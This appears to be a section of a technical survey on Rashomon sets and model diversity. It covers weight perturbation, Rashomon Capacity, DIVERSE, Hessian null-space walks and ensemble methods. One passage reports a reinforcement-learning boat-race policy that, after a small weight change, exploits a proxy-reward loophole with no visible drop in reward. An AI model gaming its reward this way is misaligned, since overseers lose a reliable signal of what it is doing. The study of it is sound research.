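Most differences between weight noise and logit noise are small. Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 draws under the original test conditions and found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did significantly better in three of the other six. The case against a special role for the weights therefore depends more on the two methods performing about equally well than on logit noise's lead on MATH-500.

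With a strong model, sampling and voting without selection gives most of the improvement. Selection matters more with weaker models, whose unfiltered answers are often wrong. On USPTO, part of the gain from logit noise comes from choosing the most common reaction class more often. With all classes weighted equally, logit noise had an accuracy of 26.7%, compared with 29.7% for weight noise.

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity with another first-order expansion. A small change in the weights changes the logits by approximately $\sigma J(x)\varepsilon$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. At $\sigma = 0.001$, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which weight noise changed the model's preferred token on Countdown. That share fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. The approximation therefore accounts well for the smaller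 noise that RandOpt uses, but not for the solution densities, which Gan and Isola measured at 0.005. Noise of that size may have effects that a simple shift in the logits does not capture.

In image classification, weight noise had even less effect. When the team perturbed DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, and fitted a new final layer to each copy, accuracy on the hardest groups of images rose by at most one percentage point. Adding random numbers to the unperturbed model's class scores raised this accuracy by 5 to 6 points on two datasets whose test images differ in kind from the training images. A simple formula that corrects for how often the model predicts each class achieved much or all of this gain.

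Gröger and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They found that adding one vector, the same for every input, to the output of each layer improves a language model on a task as much as standard fine-tuning does. On this view, the model already has the ability, and a random perturbation helps if it happens to shift the layer outputs in a suitable way. If so, random search should succeed more often where a wide range of shifts works. Across 72 combinations of model and behavior, the correlation between the width of that range and the share of successful perturbations was 0.43, so width is only part of the explanation.

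### Better models and equally good ones

Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that different specialists exist near the pretrained weights, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters. But they show that an ensemble can improve this much without any change in how the model processes its input. RandOpt's success is therefore evidence that weight noise makes models answer differently, but not that it makes them use different mechanisms.

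Different predictions also don't imply different attributions. Adding a constant to a class score can change the predicted label, but it leaves the input gradient of every class score unchanged. One has to measure directly whether models with perturbed weights have different attributions, and neither Gan and Isola nor Dufour and colleagues did so.

RandOpt also gives a poor sample of equally good models. It keeps the 50 of 5,000 perturbed models that score best on one task and discards those that match the original or score slightly lower. On Countdown, the unperturbed Llama model scores so far below the best perturbed ensemble that it makes little sense as the reference for a Rashomon set. To study underspecification in a language model, one would start from a copy already fine-tuned for the task and keep every perturbed model that scores within the tolerance.

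## Perturbations steered toward disagreement

Random noise spreads its movement over all the weights, so it rarely takes a network far in the few directions that would change a particular prediction. Steered methods search for those directions. They start from a trained network with weights $\theta^*$, the reference model, and solve some version of

$$\max_{\theta}\; D(f_\theta, f_{\theta^*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le L(\theta^*) + \varepsilon$$

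where $D$ is the difference the user cares about. It might be one applicant's score, the share of labels that change, or the distance between the two networks' internal representations.

Close to the trained weights, one can solve this problem by hand. Suppose $D$ is the change in the prediction for one input, whose gradient with respect to the weights is $g_x$, and suppose that moving the weights by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. The best move is then proportional to $H^{-1}g_x$. It goes a long way in flat directions that affect the prediction and hardly moves in steep ones. It changes the prediction by

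$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon\; g_x^\top H^{-1} g_x}$$

which is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ times the standard deviation from the Laplace approximation. For the applicant whose score depends on a single flat direction, this is the change of 0.14 that random noise came nowhere near.

The quadratic approximation becomes inaccurate over long distances, so practical methods take many small steps or test many candidates, and check the loss as they go.

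### One input and one class at a time

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, use adversarial weight perturbation to find out how far a single prediction can move. For an input $x$ and each of the $c$ classes, they look for the model within the tolerance that gives the class its highest probability:

$$\hat\theta_k = \arg\max_{\theta:\; L(\theta) \le L(\theta^*) + \varepsilon} \big[f_\theta(x)\big]_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, c$$

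The procedure is:

1. Start from the trained weights and choose an input and a class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's probability with respect to the weights, and take a small step that raises it.
3. Evaluate the network's loss on the test data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss exceeds the tolerance or the probability exceeds 0.9.
5. Record the network's predicted probabilities for the input, restore the trained weights, and move on to the next class.

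The published pseudocode does not restore the weights, and it records the probabilities after the step that took the loss over the limit. An implementation should keep the last weights that kept the loss within the limit.

Two simpler ideas did not work. Hsu and Calmon tried retraining with one person's label changed, but a single example has so little influence on the average loss that the retrained networks mostly did not fit the new label. They also tried changing every weight by the same small amount, 0.0001, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This raised the loss so much that most of the networks fell outside the tolerance, because the steps were as large in steep directions as in flat ones.

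### Rashomon Capacity

The search returns up to $c$ sets of probabilities per input, and a user needs some way to summarize how much they differ. Counting conflicting labels can exaggerate the difference, since two models that give a class 49% and 51% disagree on the label but hardly at all on the probability. Rashomon Capacity uses the probabilities themselves:

$$m_C(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P}\; \inf_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,q\big)$$

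$P$ assigns a weight to each model in the Rashomon set, and $q$ is a central prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures, in bits, how far a model's prediction is from $q$. The formula minimizes the weighted average divergence over $q$ for given weights, then maximizes that minimum over the weights. The capacity is 1 if all models give the same probabilities. It reaches $c$ if, for every class, some model is certain of that class.

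Suppose two models give a loan applicant a 30% and a 70% chance of repaying. The center is 50%, and each model is $0.7\log_2(0.7/0.5) + 0.3\log_2(0.3/0.5) = 0.119$ bits away from it, so the capacity is $2^{0.119}$, or 1.09. Adding a model that predicts 55% doesn't change the capacity, because 55% lies between the other two predictions. A large set can therefore have a low capacity. Three models that predict 45%, 50% and 60% have a capacity of 1.01, while two that predict 10% and 85% have a capacity of 1.37.

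The value of 1.09 looks small for a disagreement that would reverse most lending decisions. Hsu and Calmon warn about this and treat anything above 1.1 as potentially significant. However, some capacities in their appendix are higher than the definition gives, such as 1.3 instead of 1.11 for predictions of 10% and 50%. Thresholds from the appendix may therefore not carry over to another implementation.

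Hsu and Calmon prove that at most $c$ models determine the capacity for any one input, however large the Rashomon set. For a yes-or-no decision, these are the models with the highest and lowest scores, so two searches per input are enough. With more classes, the models that maximize each class's score may not be those that determine the capacity, so the method can underestimate it.

On three tabular datasets and CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation found higher capacities than retraining 100 networks did (50 for CIFAR-10). This is expected of a method that seeks out extreme scores, but the comparison is rough. The two methods used different splits of the data, and on a dataset of high school students, the network chosen for perturbation was 70.4% accurate while the retrained ones averaged 62.5%.

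A more basic problem is that a flexible network can change its answer for one person with almost no increase in overall error. Hsu and Calmon give the example of 1,000 test cases and a tolerance of one error. If the class of models is rich enough, then for each case there is a model that gets only that case wrong. Every case then receives conflicting predictions, although any two of these models disagree on at most two cases. Adversarial weight perturbation can find such models, which belong to the Rashomon set but might never be produced by training. Whether they matter depends on what the sample is for.

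The method needs a separate search for each input and class, so covering the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take 100,000 searches, each with repeated gradient steps and loss checks. Hsu and Calmon held out only 1% of the images for this experiment. Retraining does not have to be repeated for each input and class, since a hundred retrained networks give a hundred predictions for every input.

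Hsu and Calmon describe their method as needing less computation than retraining, while *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, which Hsu co-authored, calls both slow because both train repeatedly. These accounts may differ because the method needs only two short searches for one rejected applicant but soon becomes impractical for a whole population.

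### One vector for the whole network

Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, look for models that change many predictions at once. They freeze the trained network and insert layers that rescale and shift the input to each unit's activation function:

$$h \;\to\; \gamma(z) \odot h + \beta(z), \qquad \gamma(z) = 1 + \tanh(zW_\gamma), \qquad \beta(z) = \tanh(zW_\beta)$$

Here $h$ contains the units' inputs, and $z$ is a short latent vector of $d$ numbers that all the inserted layers share. The matrices $W_\gamma$ and $W_\beta$ are random and fixed, so $z$ alone determines the model. At $z = 0$, every $\gamma$ is 1 and every $\beta$ is 0, which gives the reference model. If $z$ is the single number 1 and a unit's entries in the two matrices are 0.5 and −0.5, the unit's input is multiplied by 1.46 and then lowered by 0.46.

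Scaling and shifting a unit's input has the same effect as changing its incoming weights and bias. The method is therefore a form of weight perturbation, except where it also rescales the skip connections of a residual network. It can reach only a $d$-dimensional surface in a space of millions of dimensions, but $d$ is small enough that it can search the surface without gradients.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. In each generation, the algorithm draws several values of $z$ from a normal distribution and ranks the resulting models by a fitness score. It then moves the center of the distribution toward the better ones and adjusts its shape to favor directions that have worked. The fitness score is

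$$F(z) = \big[\lambda\,\mathrm{TVD}(z) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Dis}(z)\big]\cdot \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\Delta(z)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\Big), \qquad \Delta(z) = \frac{L(z) - L_{\mathrm{ref}}}{L_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

$\mathrm{Dis}$ is the share of training inputs for which a model's predicted label differs from the reference model's. $\mathrm{TVD}$ is the total variation distance between the two models' class probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Eerlings and colleagues weight the two terms equally, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The exponential factor penalizes models whose training loss differs from the reference model's.

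With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a model that has the reference loss and a disagreement of 0.04 scores 0.04. A model with 5% more loss and a disagreement of 0.10 scores $0.10 \times 0.61 = 0.061$, so it ranks higher. One with 10% more loss and a disagreement of 0.20 scores only 0.027. Because the penalty is gradual, the search can pass through models slightly outside the tolerance. A final check on validation data removes any models that exceed the tolerance, and diversity is measured on a separate test set.

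Because $\Delta$ is squared, the score also penalizes models with a lower loss than the reference. The loss increase is relative, so for a network with a training loss of 0.001, an increase of 0.0001 counts as 10%. The score rewards disagreement with the reference but not among the candidates, so as the search converges, many of the models it returns may disagree with the reference in the same way.

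Eerlings and colleagues tested the method on a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), a ResNet-50 for chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how long each method took to produce 162 candidate models on one desktop graphics card.

| Dataset | Retraining | Dropout | DIVERSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29 min 39 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 2 h 9 min | 1 min 32 s | 1 min 49 s |
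| CIFAR-10 | 3 h 17 min | 1 min 58 s | 2 min 11 s |

Retraining still had the highest diversity in most cases. DIVERSE did better than dropout on CIFAR-10 and on most measures for MNIST, with mixed results on PneumoniaMNIST. These comparisons favor DIVERSE because, for each tolerance, Eerlings and colleagues report its best configuration among six sizes of $z$, five step sizes and ten starting points, while dropout ran with preset parameters. The runtimes cover a single configuration and exclude this search. Dropout also had an advantage, because its models were selected on the same test data used to measure their diversity.

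Giving $z$ more dimensions should allow more varied models, but it made the search fail on the two harder datasets. With two or four dimensions, the method found models within every tolerance. With eight, it found them only at tolerances of 0.03 or more, and with 16 or more it found none. Eerlings and colleagues attribute this to the more complex search landscape of deep networks. The size of the first steps may also matter, because it grows with the number of dimensions. With an initial step size of 0.1, the first candidates around $z = 0$ rescale a typical unit by about 7% if $z$ has two dimensions and by about 20% if it has 16, in every layer at once. Using smaller random matrices for larger $z$ would show whether the number of dimensions is itself the problem.

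The team also tested the method on a small vision transformer, but only with two dimensions. To find where the disagreement came from, they switched off one inserted layer at a time. Early layers contributed most in the digit network and middle layers in VGG-16, while some late layers reduced the disagreement. Searching only the layers that matter might therefore be more efficient.

Eerlings and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not differ in interpretable or causally meaningful ways. The fitness score depends only on outputs, so it does not ensure such differences.

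### Following the flat directions

Neither method identifies in advance which steps will leave the loss unchanged. The Hessian provides this information, and Madras and colleagues used it to compute their flat-direction score as part of a method they call local ensembles.

Madras and colleagues also tested whether the score could expose a shortcut. They trained a network to label faces as male or not, using only photographs in which this label matched another attribute, such as wearing glasses. In two further tests, "attractive" replaced "male". On photographs where the two attributes conflicted, the networks were wrong at least 90% of the time. A version of the score based on the loss gradient ranked a conflicting photograph above an ordinary one 77% and 68% of the time for "male", but less than half the time for "attractive". A version based on predictions did so 36% to 58% of the time.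 The flat directions around one network therefore do not reliably show whether it has learned a shortcut. Madras and colleagues also say that local ensembles cannot fully replace retrained ones, which can reveal other modes.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, move the network along its flat directions to produce new models. Their aim in most experiments is almost the reverse of DIVERSE's. They keep the outputs fixed and look for networks that arrive at them differently. Instead of the task loss, they therefore use a function-matching loss:

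$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_x \big\| f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x) \big\|^2$$

They estimate it on a fixed sample of inputs, the probe set. This loss and its gradient are both exactly zero at the reference network. Training usually stops while the task loss still has a small gradient, so the task loss can rise even along a direction with no curvature.

The method repeats four steps:

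1. Find directions in which the Hessian of the function-matching loss is nearly zero, and take a small step along one of them.
2. Repair the outputs with a few gradient steps that lower the function-matching loss.
3. Check the loss. If it exceeds a ceiling, undo the step and try a smaller one.
4. Recompute the flat directions from time to time, because they change as the weights move.

The repair corrects only part of the damage from a large step, and small steps preserve the function better. In one test, twelve repair steps after each large step reduced the final task loss from 6.6 to 3.6 times its original value.

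To steer the walk, one chooses a differentiable goal $\varphi$, such as the difference between the two networks' internal representations. Following its gradient directly would soon break the function. Huang and colleagues use a soft projection, which shrinks the gradient in steep directions:

$$d = \Big(I + \frac{H}{\mu}\Big)^{-1} \nabla\varphi$$

In a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$, the formula divides the gradient by $1 + \lambda_i/\mu$. With $\mu = 0.001$, the gradient keeps 99% of its size where the curvature is 0.00001, half where it is 0.001, and about 0.1% where it is 1. The formula is a damped version of the best move $H^{-1}g_x$, and the damping prevents enormous steps in the flattest directions. A larger $\mu$ makes the representation change faster but lets the function drift more.

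Like local ensembles, the method avoids storing the full Hessian, which would need about two million gigabytes for a transformer with 22 million weights. Each step takes about a minute on a data-center chip for a network of this size, so a walk of 336 steps takes five to six hours.

### Same memory, different dynamics

Huang and colleagues first applied the method to small recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every time step. The networks received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep reporting the latest pulse on each. After ordinary training, they stored each of the eight combinations of latest pulses as a fixed point, a state that stays unchanged until another pulse arrives.

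A walk in a random flat direction eliminated these fixed points. The internal state kept drifting, but it stayed within one of eight regions, and most of the drift was in directions that do not affect the output. Walks steered toward different representations or dynamics changed the number of fixed points. All the networks remained more than 99.9% accurate. The steered networks were closer to the reference network in their weights than ten independently trained networks were, but much further from it in their representations.

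The networks no longer matched on unusual inputs. When pulses were rare or weak, the network that had been steered toward different dynamics lost accuracy before the reference network did, so its memory was less robust in ways that the ordinary test did not measure.

After 8,000 further steps of ordinary training, these solutions had not moved back toward the reference. Training can evidently maintain them, even if it does not normally find them.

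A simpler alternative is to maximize the difference with a penalty on the task loss. In a 600-step comparison, this method exceeded the loss ceiling within the first 20 steps and gained most of its difference while the loss was high. The flat-direction walk reached a larger difference at every level of loss.

### A vision transformer with rearranged representations

Huang and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and tried to change its representations as much as possible while holding its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places. They measured similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks by which images have similar representations in each, and equals 1 if those similarities match.

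By the end of the walk, the weights had changed by only 1.3% and ImageNet accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point. Yet the network's representations were less similar to the original's than were those of seven other trained models and even an untrained network. A second similarity measure, based on each image's nearest neighbors, also fell, although the walk was not steered to lower it. Random noise that lowered accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so general damage to the network does not explain the change.

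Huang and colleagues say the networks they find have different internal mechanisms. For the transformer, this is true only if "mechanism" means internal processing. Under Lubana and colleagues' definition, two networks have the same mechanism if they give the same outputs under every intervention, even if their internal processing differs. The experiment did not compare the networks' attributions. These could differ, because two networks can give the same outputs on 512 images and still have different gradients there, but nobody has shown that they do.

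The amount of disagreement one can find also depends on what one holds fixed. The team repeated the walk on 512 ImageNet images, holding fixed either the complete outputs, the loss on each image, or only the average loss. The table shows the percentage of images that kept their original label as CKA fell.

| Held fixed | CKA of 0.8 | CKA of 0.6 | CKA of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
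| Loss on each image | 91.6 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| Average loss | 83.1 | 81.1 | 79.3 |

Holding the average loss fixed is closest to sampling a Rashomon set, and it changed about a fifth of the labels. Both walks that fixed only the loss also lost much more accuracy on new images. The standard version of the method explores only the part of the Rashomon set where predictions agree, so it is useful for finding different explanations of the same answer but not for finding people whose decisions would change.

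### Policies that earn the same reward differently

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions to earn reward. Huang and colleagues hold an estimate of the reward fixed and push the policy's actions away from those of the original policy.

In one task, an agent must find the source of an odor in the wind. The original policy headed straight into the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent, while the alternative followed the plume's edge. Both did about equally well under the training conditions. With sparse odor or noisy wind, the original failed every time, but the alternative succeeded in some episodes, so a steered search can also lead to a more robust model.

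The other task, the boat race, is a standard example of a badly specified reward. The designer wants the agent to go around a track clockwise, but the proxy reward the agent would normally see gives three points each time it enters an arrow tile from the correct side. An agent can exploit this by stepping on and off the same tile. Huang and colleagues began with ten policies that went around the track as intended and searched for different behavior that earned a similar proxy reward. The three most divergent of the ten endpoints exploited the loophole and made no net progress.

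Huang and colleagues trained the ten starting policies on the true score, which measures progress around the track, because an agent trained on the proxy reward alone finds the exploit by itself. For this task, ordinary retraining on the proxy would have revealed the problem. The new finding is that a small change in the weights can turn a well-behaved policy into one that exploits the reward, without a drop in proxy reward that would signal the change.

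### A finite probe set and a local search

The function-matching loss constrains the network only on the probe set. Huang and colleagues tested how well the constraint held for the transformer on four other sets of images, including drawings and sketches. The original and altered networks largely agreed on which images they classified correctly, with a chance-adjusted agreement of about 0.8 out of 1. This was generally higher than the agreement between the original and copies whose final training stage used another seed. When the walk targeted nearest neighbors instead of CKA, agreement dropped to around 0.75, below that of the reseeded copies. A larger probe set preserved the function better, but computing time grew in proportion.

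The search also stays within a connected region around one network, so it cannot detect solutions in separate regions. Huang and colleagues suggest alternating it with retraining. In a test on the memory task, they trained a new network after each walk, with a penalty for resembling any of the networks found so far. Each new network differed more in its dynamics from all the earlier ones than independently trained networks differed from one another. This combination explores more widely than the walk alone, but every round requires a full training run.

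## How the diversity compares with independent retraining

Independent retraining defines the underspecification set, so it is the natural standard for methods that use less compute. A good substitute would produce networks that differ from one another about as much as retrained ones do, at the same accuracy. A comparison has to check diversity and accuracy together, because any sampler can produce more disagreement by letting accuracy fall.

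### The diversity–accuracy plane

Fort and colleagues compare samplers by plotting each sampled network as a point, with its accuracy $a$ on one axis and $d/(1-a)$ on the other. Here $d$ is the share of test inputs that the network and a reference network label differently. Dividing by the error rate $1-a$ corrects for less accurate networks, which can disagree more often because they have more wrong answers.

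Two idealized curves help to read the plot. Suppose the reference network has accuracy $a^*$ and there are $C$ classes. If the two networks make their mistakes independently, the disagreement is

$$d_{\text{upper}} = (1-a^*)\,a + a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The first two terms cover inputs that only one network gets right, and the last covers inputs on which both choose wrong labels but not the same one. For the lower curve, the sampled network is just the reference network with a random share of its labels changed. The share that lowers its accuracy from $a^*$ to $a$ is

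$$d_{\text{lower}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C a^* - 1}$$

With ten classes, a reference accuracy of 71% and a sampled network at 65%, the disagreement is 52.7% on the upper curve and 8.9% on the lower one. Dividing by the sampled network's error rate of 0.35 gives 1.51 and 0.25. A point near the lower curve suggests a damaged copy of the reference, and one near the upper curve suggests a new solution. Points can also fall outside the two curves. The ratio would be 1.83 for two networks that never err on the same image, and 0.17 for a copy that has only lost correct answers.

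The team tested four ways of sampling around one trained network. The first steps away from it in random directions, and the second applies dropout. The third adds separate Gaussian noise to each weight, and the fourth adds low-rank noise that moves many weights together, so these two resemble the two parts of SWAG's noise. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, retrained networks combined accuracy and diversity better than any of the four samplers. The gap was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks, where avoiding retraining would save the most compute.

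Much of the disagreement that the samplers produce is on images the reference network misclassifies. In the best-fitting model of the CIFAR-100 samples, the reference network's correct labels change with probability $p$ and its wrong labels change with probability $p^{0.22}$, so if 5% of the correct labels change, about half of the wrong ones do.

The difference is also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They drew five networks with each method and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the networks' predicted probabilities are from their average. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for checkpoints from a single run, 0.087 for low-rank noise and 0.034 for separate noise on each weight.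 No answer is right for these images, so disagreement is a useful warning that the predictions are unreliable, but five nearly identical networks would give little warning.

A strict Rashomon tolerance would probably make the samplers look worse. When Fort and colleagues averaged predictions on CIFAR-10, they kept sampled networks with validation accuracy as low as 65%, although the original network's test accuracy was 71%. Their low-loss tunnel shows that accurate and different networks exist away from the endpoints, but random steps from one endpoint rarely reach them.

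They also separated the two effects of the seed. Changing either the initial weights or the order of the training examples made predictions more diverse, and the initial weights mattered more. Data order mattered more at higher learning rates. This agrees with what Apicella and colleagues found on tabular data. With both fixed, repeated runs gave identical predictions on a TPU, Google's specialized chip, but not on a GPU.

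### Staying in one basin

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the benefit of a deep ensemble is available inside one basin. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of independently trained networks. To check whether five networks share a basin, they took random weighted averages of all five sets of weights and compared the accuracy of the averaged network with that of the original five. Accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for independently trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100, whereas it should hardly fall for a connected ensemble, whose networks share a basin.

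They built connected ensembles in two main ways. In the first, they trained one network, then kept training it at a constant learning rate and saved a copy each time it had trained for the length of another full run. In the second, five copies shared their early training and then continued separately, each with its own data order, as in Frankle and colleagues' experiment. They also tried reordering the units of independently trained networks, which would have kept all of their diversity. The reordered networks still lost at least 41 points on CIFAR-100 when averaged, because each could be aligned with a reference network but not with all the others at once.

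The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-20. The last column is a version of branching that uses knowledge from other basins.

| Dataset | Average single network | Deep ensemble | Continued training | Branched | Branched with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01 | 94.43 | 94.00 | 94.17 | 94.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44 | 78.15 | 74.95 | 75.92 | 77.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36 | 62.85 | 58.36 | 59.83 | 62.61 |

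On CIFAR-10 even the deep ensemble gained only 1.4 points, so branching could not reduce the gain by much. On CIFAR-100 the deep ensemble was 4.7 points more accurate than its average member, and the branched ensemble only 2.4. Branching earlier gave more diverse networks, but branching too early broke the connection between them. Branching also saves little compute. On CIFAR-100 the copies shared 40 of 190 epochs, so five networks need 790 epochs instead of 950.

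Distillation trains one network to imitate another's predicted probabilities. Lion and colleagues started each new network from the branching point of the first, and had it imitate a different member of the deep ensemble. For each training example, the loss was

$$(1-\beta)\,\tau^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_j^{(\tau)}\,\|\,p_\theta^{(\tau)}\big) - \beta \log p_\theta(y)$$

where $p_j$ and $p_\theta$ are the predictions of the imitated network and the new one, and $y$ is the correct label. The temperature $\tau = 3$ makes both sets of probabilities less extreme, and $\beta = 0.2$ puts most of the emphasis on imitation. The resulting networks stayed in one basin and nearly matched the deep ensemble. Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains enough functional diversity for a competitive ensemble, although they could find it only with help from other basins.

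The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion about diversity. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the average accuracy of the branched networks from 73.5% to 75.3%. The ensemble was then 2.2 points more accurate than its average member, compared with 2.4 points without distillation. So the recovered accuracy came with better individual networks, not a larger gain from averaging them.

Lion and colleagues argue that better training alone can't explain the result, because distilling the members of an ordinary deep ensemble raised the ensemble's accuracy only from 78.15% to 78.42%. But the members' own accuracy also rose, to 75.2%, and the gain from averaging them fell from 4.7 points to 3.2, so distillation seems to make networks both more accurate and more alike. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a single basin can hold an accurate ensemble, but not that it holds all the different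 functions retraining would find. Small vision transformers recovered less of the deep ensemble's accuracy, reaching 39.5% with branching and 42.3% with distillation on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 44.1% for the deep ensemble.

These results don't contradict those of Fort and colleagues, whose samplers start from a fully trained network. Branching starts much earlier in training, when the network can still develop in different ways.

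### Training a whole region at once

Other methods make diversity part of training. Fast geometric ensembling, which Garipov and colleagues introduced along with their curves, collects several networks near the end of one training run:

1. Train a network for about 80% of the usual time.
2. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, in cycles of two to four epochs.
3. Save a copy of the weights whenever the learning rate reaches its minimum.
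4. Average the predictions of all the saved networks.

A high learning rate moves the weights to a new place, and a low one brings the loss back down. The table compares the percentage test error of ResNet-164 under this method and under independent training for the same total number of epochs.

| Data and method | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, independent | 21.5 | 19.04 | 18.59 |
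| CIFAR-100, fast geometric | 20.2 | 18.67 | 18.21 |
| CIFAR-10, independent | 4.72 | 4.10 | 3.77 |
| CIFAR-10, fast geometric | 4.54 | 4.21 | 3.98 |

With one run, the fast method always does better, because its ensemble is compared with a single network. With more runs, it stays ahead on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. Each run provides six networks, so after three runs the fast method averages 18 networks at prediction time, while independent retraining averages three. Both methods have then started from three different sets of initial weights.

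Networks from a single fast run are less diverse than independently trained ones. On CIFAR-100, two networks from the same fast run gave different labels to 14.57% of test images, compared with 19.97% for two independently trained networks. The fast networks were also slightly less accurate individually, at 78.0% against 78.5%. Fort and colleagues' plot divides disagreement by the error rate on its vertical axis, which gives 0.66 for the fast networks and 0.93 for the independently trained ones. Independent mistakes would give 1.78, so even independently trained networks share many of their errors.

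Snapshot ensembles, an earlier method, use cycles of 20 to 40 epochs from the start of training. Their saved networks are about six times as far apart in weight space as those in fast geometric ensembles, but they were less accurate as ensembles in all of Garipov and colleagues' comparisons on CIFAR. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ranks snapshot ensembles between deep ensembles and single-basin methods, such as SWAG and dropout, in diversity.

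Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, train a whole line of networks from scratch. They start with two random sets of weights, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. For each mini-batch they draw a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and lower

$$\ell\big((1-\alpha)\omega_1 + \alpha\omega_2\big) + \beta \cos^2(\omega_1, \omega_2)$$

by changing both ends of the line. The first term is the ordinary loss of a network on the line. The second keeps the ends nearly perpendicular, as the weights of independently trained networks are. Without it, averaging two networks from the line brought little benefit, which suggests that they were too similar.

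With the penalty, an ensemble of two networks from opposite ends of a line came close to, matched or beat an ensemble of two independently trained networks, for about the compute of one training run. The position of the sampled networks mattered more than their number. Wortsman and colleagues also trained simplexes, which extend a line to more corners (a triangle has three), and six random networks from a simplex with six corners made a less accurate ensemble than two from the ends of a line.

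On ImageNet, networks on the same line also differed in their accuracy on images with added snow or altered contrast, even when their accuracy on normal images was similar. D'Amour and colleagues had found this kind of variation between seeds, and here it occurred within one linearly connected region. In another test, Wortsman and colleagues found two linearly connected networks that were individually no better than ordinary ones but made a better ensemble than an ordinary pair. Such pairs therefore exist, but finding this one took 300 epochs of training instead of 100.

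Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, start from finished networks instead. They add corners one at a time, and train each new corner to minimize

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} L(\phi_h) - \lambda \log V$$

where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_H$ are random networks from inside the simplex, $V$ is its volume, and $H = 5$. The volume term keeps the simplex from shrinking to a point. The corners can connect several trained networks, or extend outward from just one. This needs fewer trained networks than a star model does.

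To make an ensemble, Benton and colleagues build a separate simplex around each of several independently trained networks and average the predictions of networks drawn from all the simplexes. An ensemble of three VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 had an error of about 6.2%, and adding two corners to each network to form a triangle lowered it to about 5.7%. Each new corner took 10 epochs, compared with 200 for a network trained from scratch, so the six corners increased training time by a tenth. The method improves on the deep ensemble but still uses its three separate modes, and it averages 25 networks instead of three.

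These results seem to conflict mostly because the studies hold different things equal. Fast geometric ensembling and simplexes beat deep ensembles at the same training compute, but they average many more networks. When they start from several independent runs, they also keep the diversity those runs provide. Most of the favorable results concern ensemble accuracy, which can improve because each network is better or because many small errors cancel. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) proposes a more informative measure, the share of inputs on which models agree on a wrong answer, since averaging cannot correct a shared mistake.

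### Local samples on top of separate modes

Fort and colleagues found that separate modes and local samples have complementary benefits. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining them also helps in larger ensembles. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, covering images, movie reviews and molecules. They then built ensembles of up to 20 networks, with and without local samples around each one. The local samples came from SWAG or from a plain or refined Laplace approximation of the last layer.

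The researchers ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5 by the probability they gave to the correct answers on test data. For single networks, SWAG averaged 1.4 and an ordinary network 4.6. For ensembles of 20, the order reversed, and SWAG averaged 3.1 while the plain deep ensemble averaged 2.2. Performance had leveled off by 200 samples, so the reversal was not due to too few samples. Shrinking the local noise improved the predictions in nearly all the image tests. With many modes available, the noise apparently blurred the predictions more than it added useful alternatives.

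Large ensembles with local samples were still slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they did worse on familiar ones. SWAG also needs roughly 100 times the memory of a plain ensemble when it saves 100 deviations per network, as in most of these experiments. Jordahn and colleagues recommend local samples mainly when there is room for only a few networks, and in that case they prefer the last-layer method because it adds little memory.

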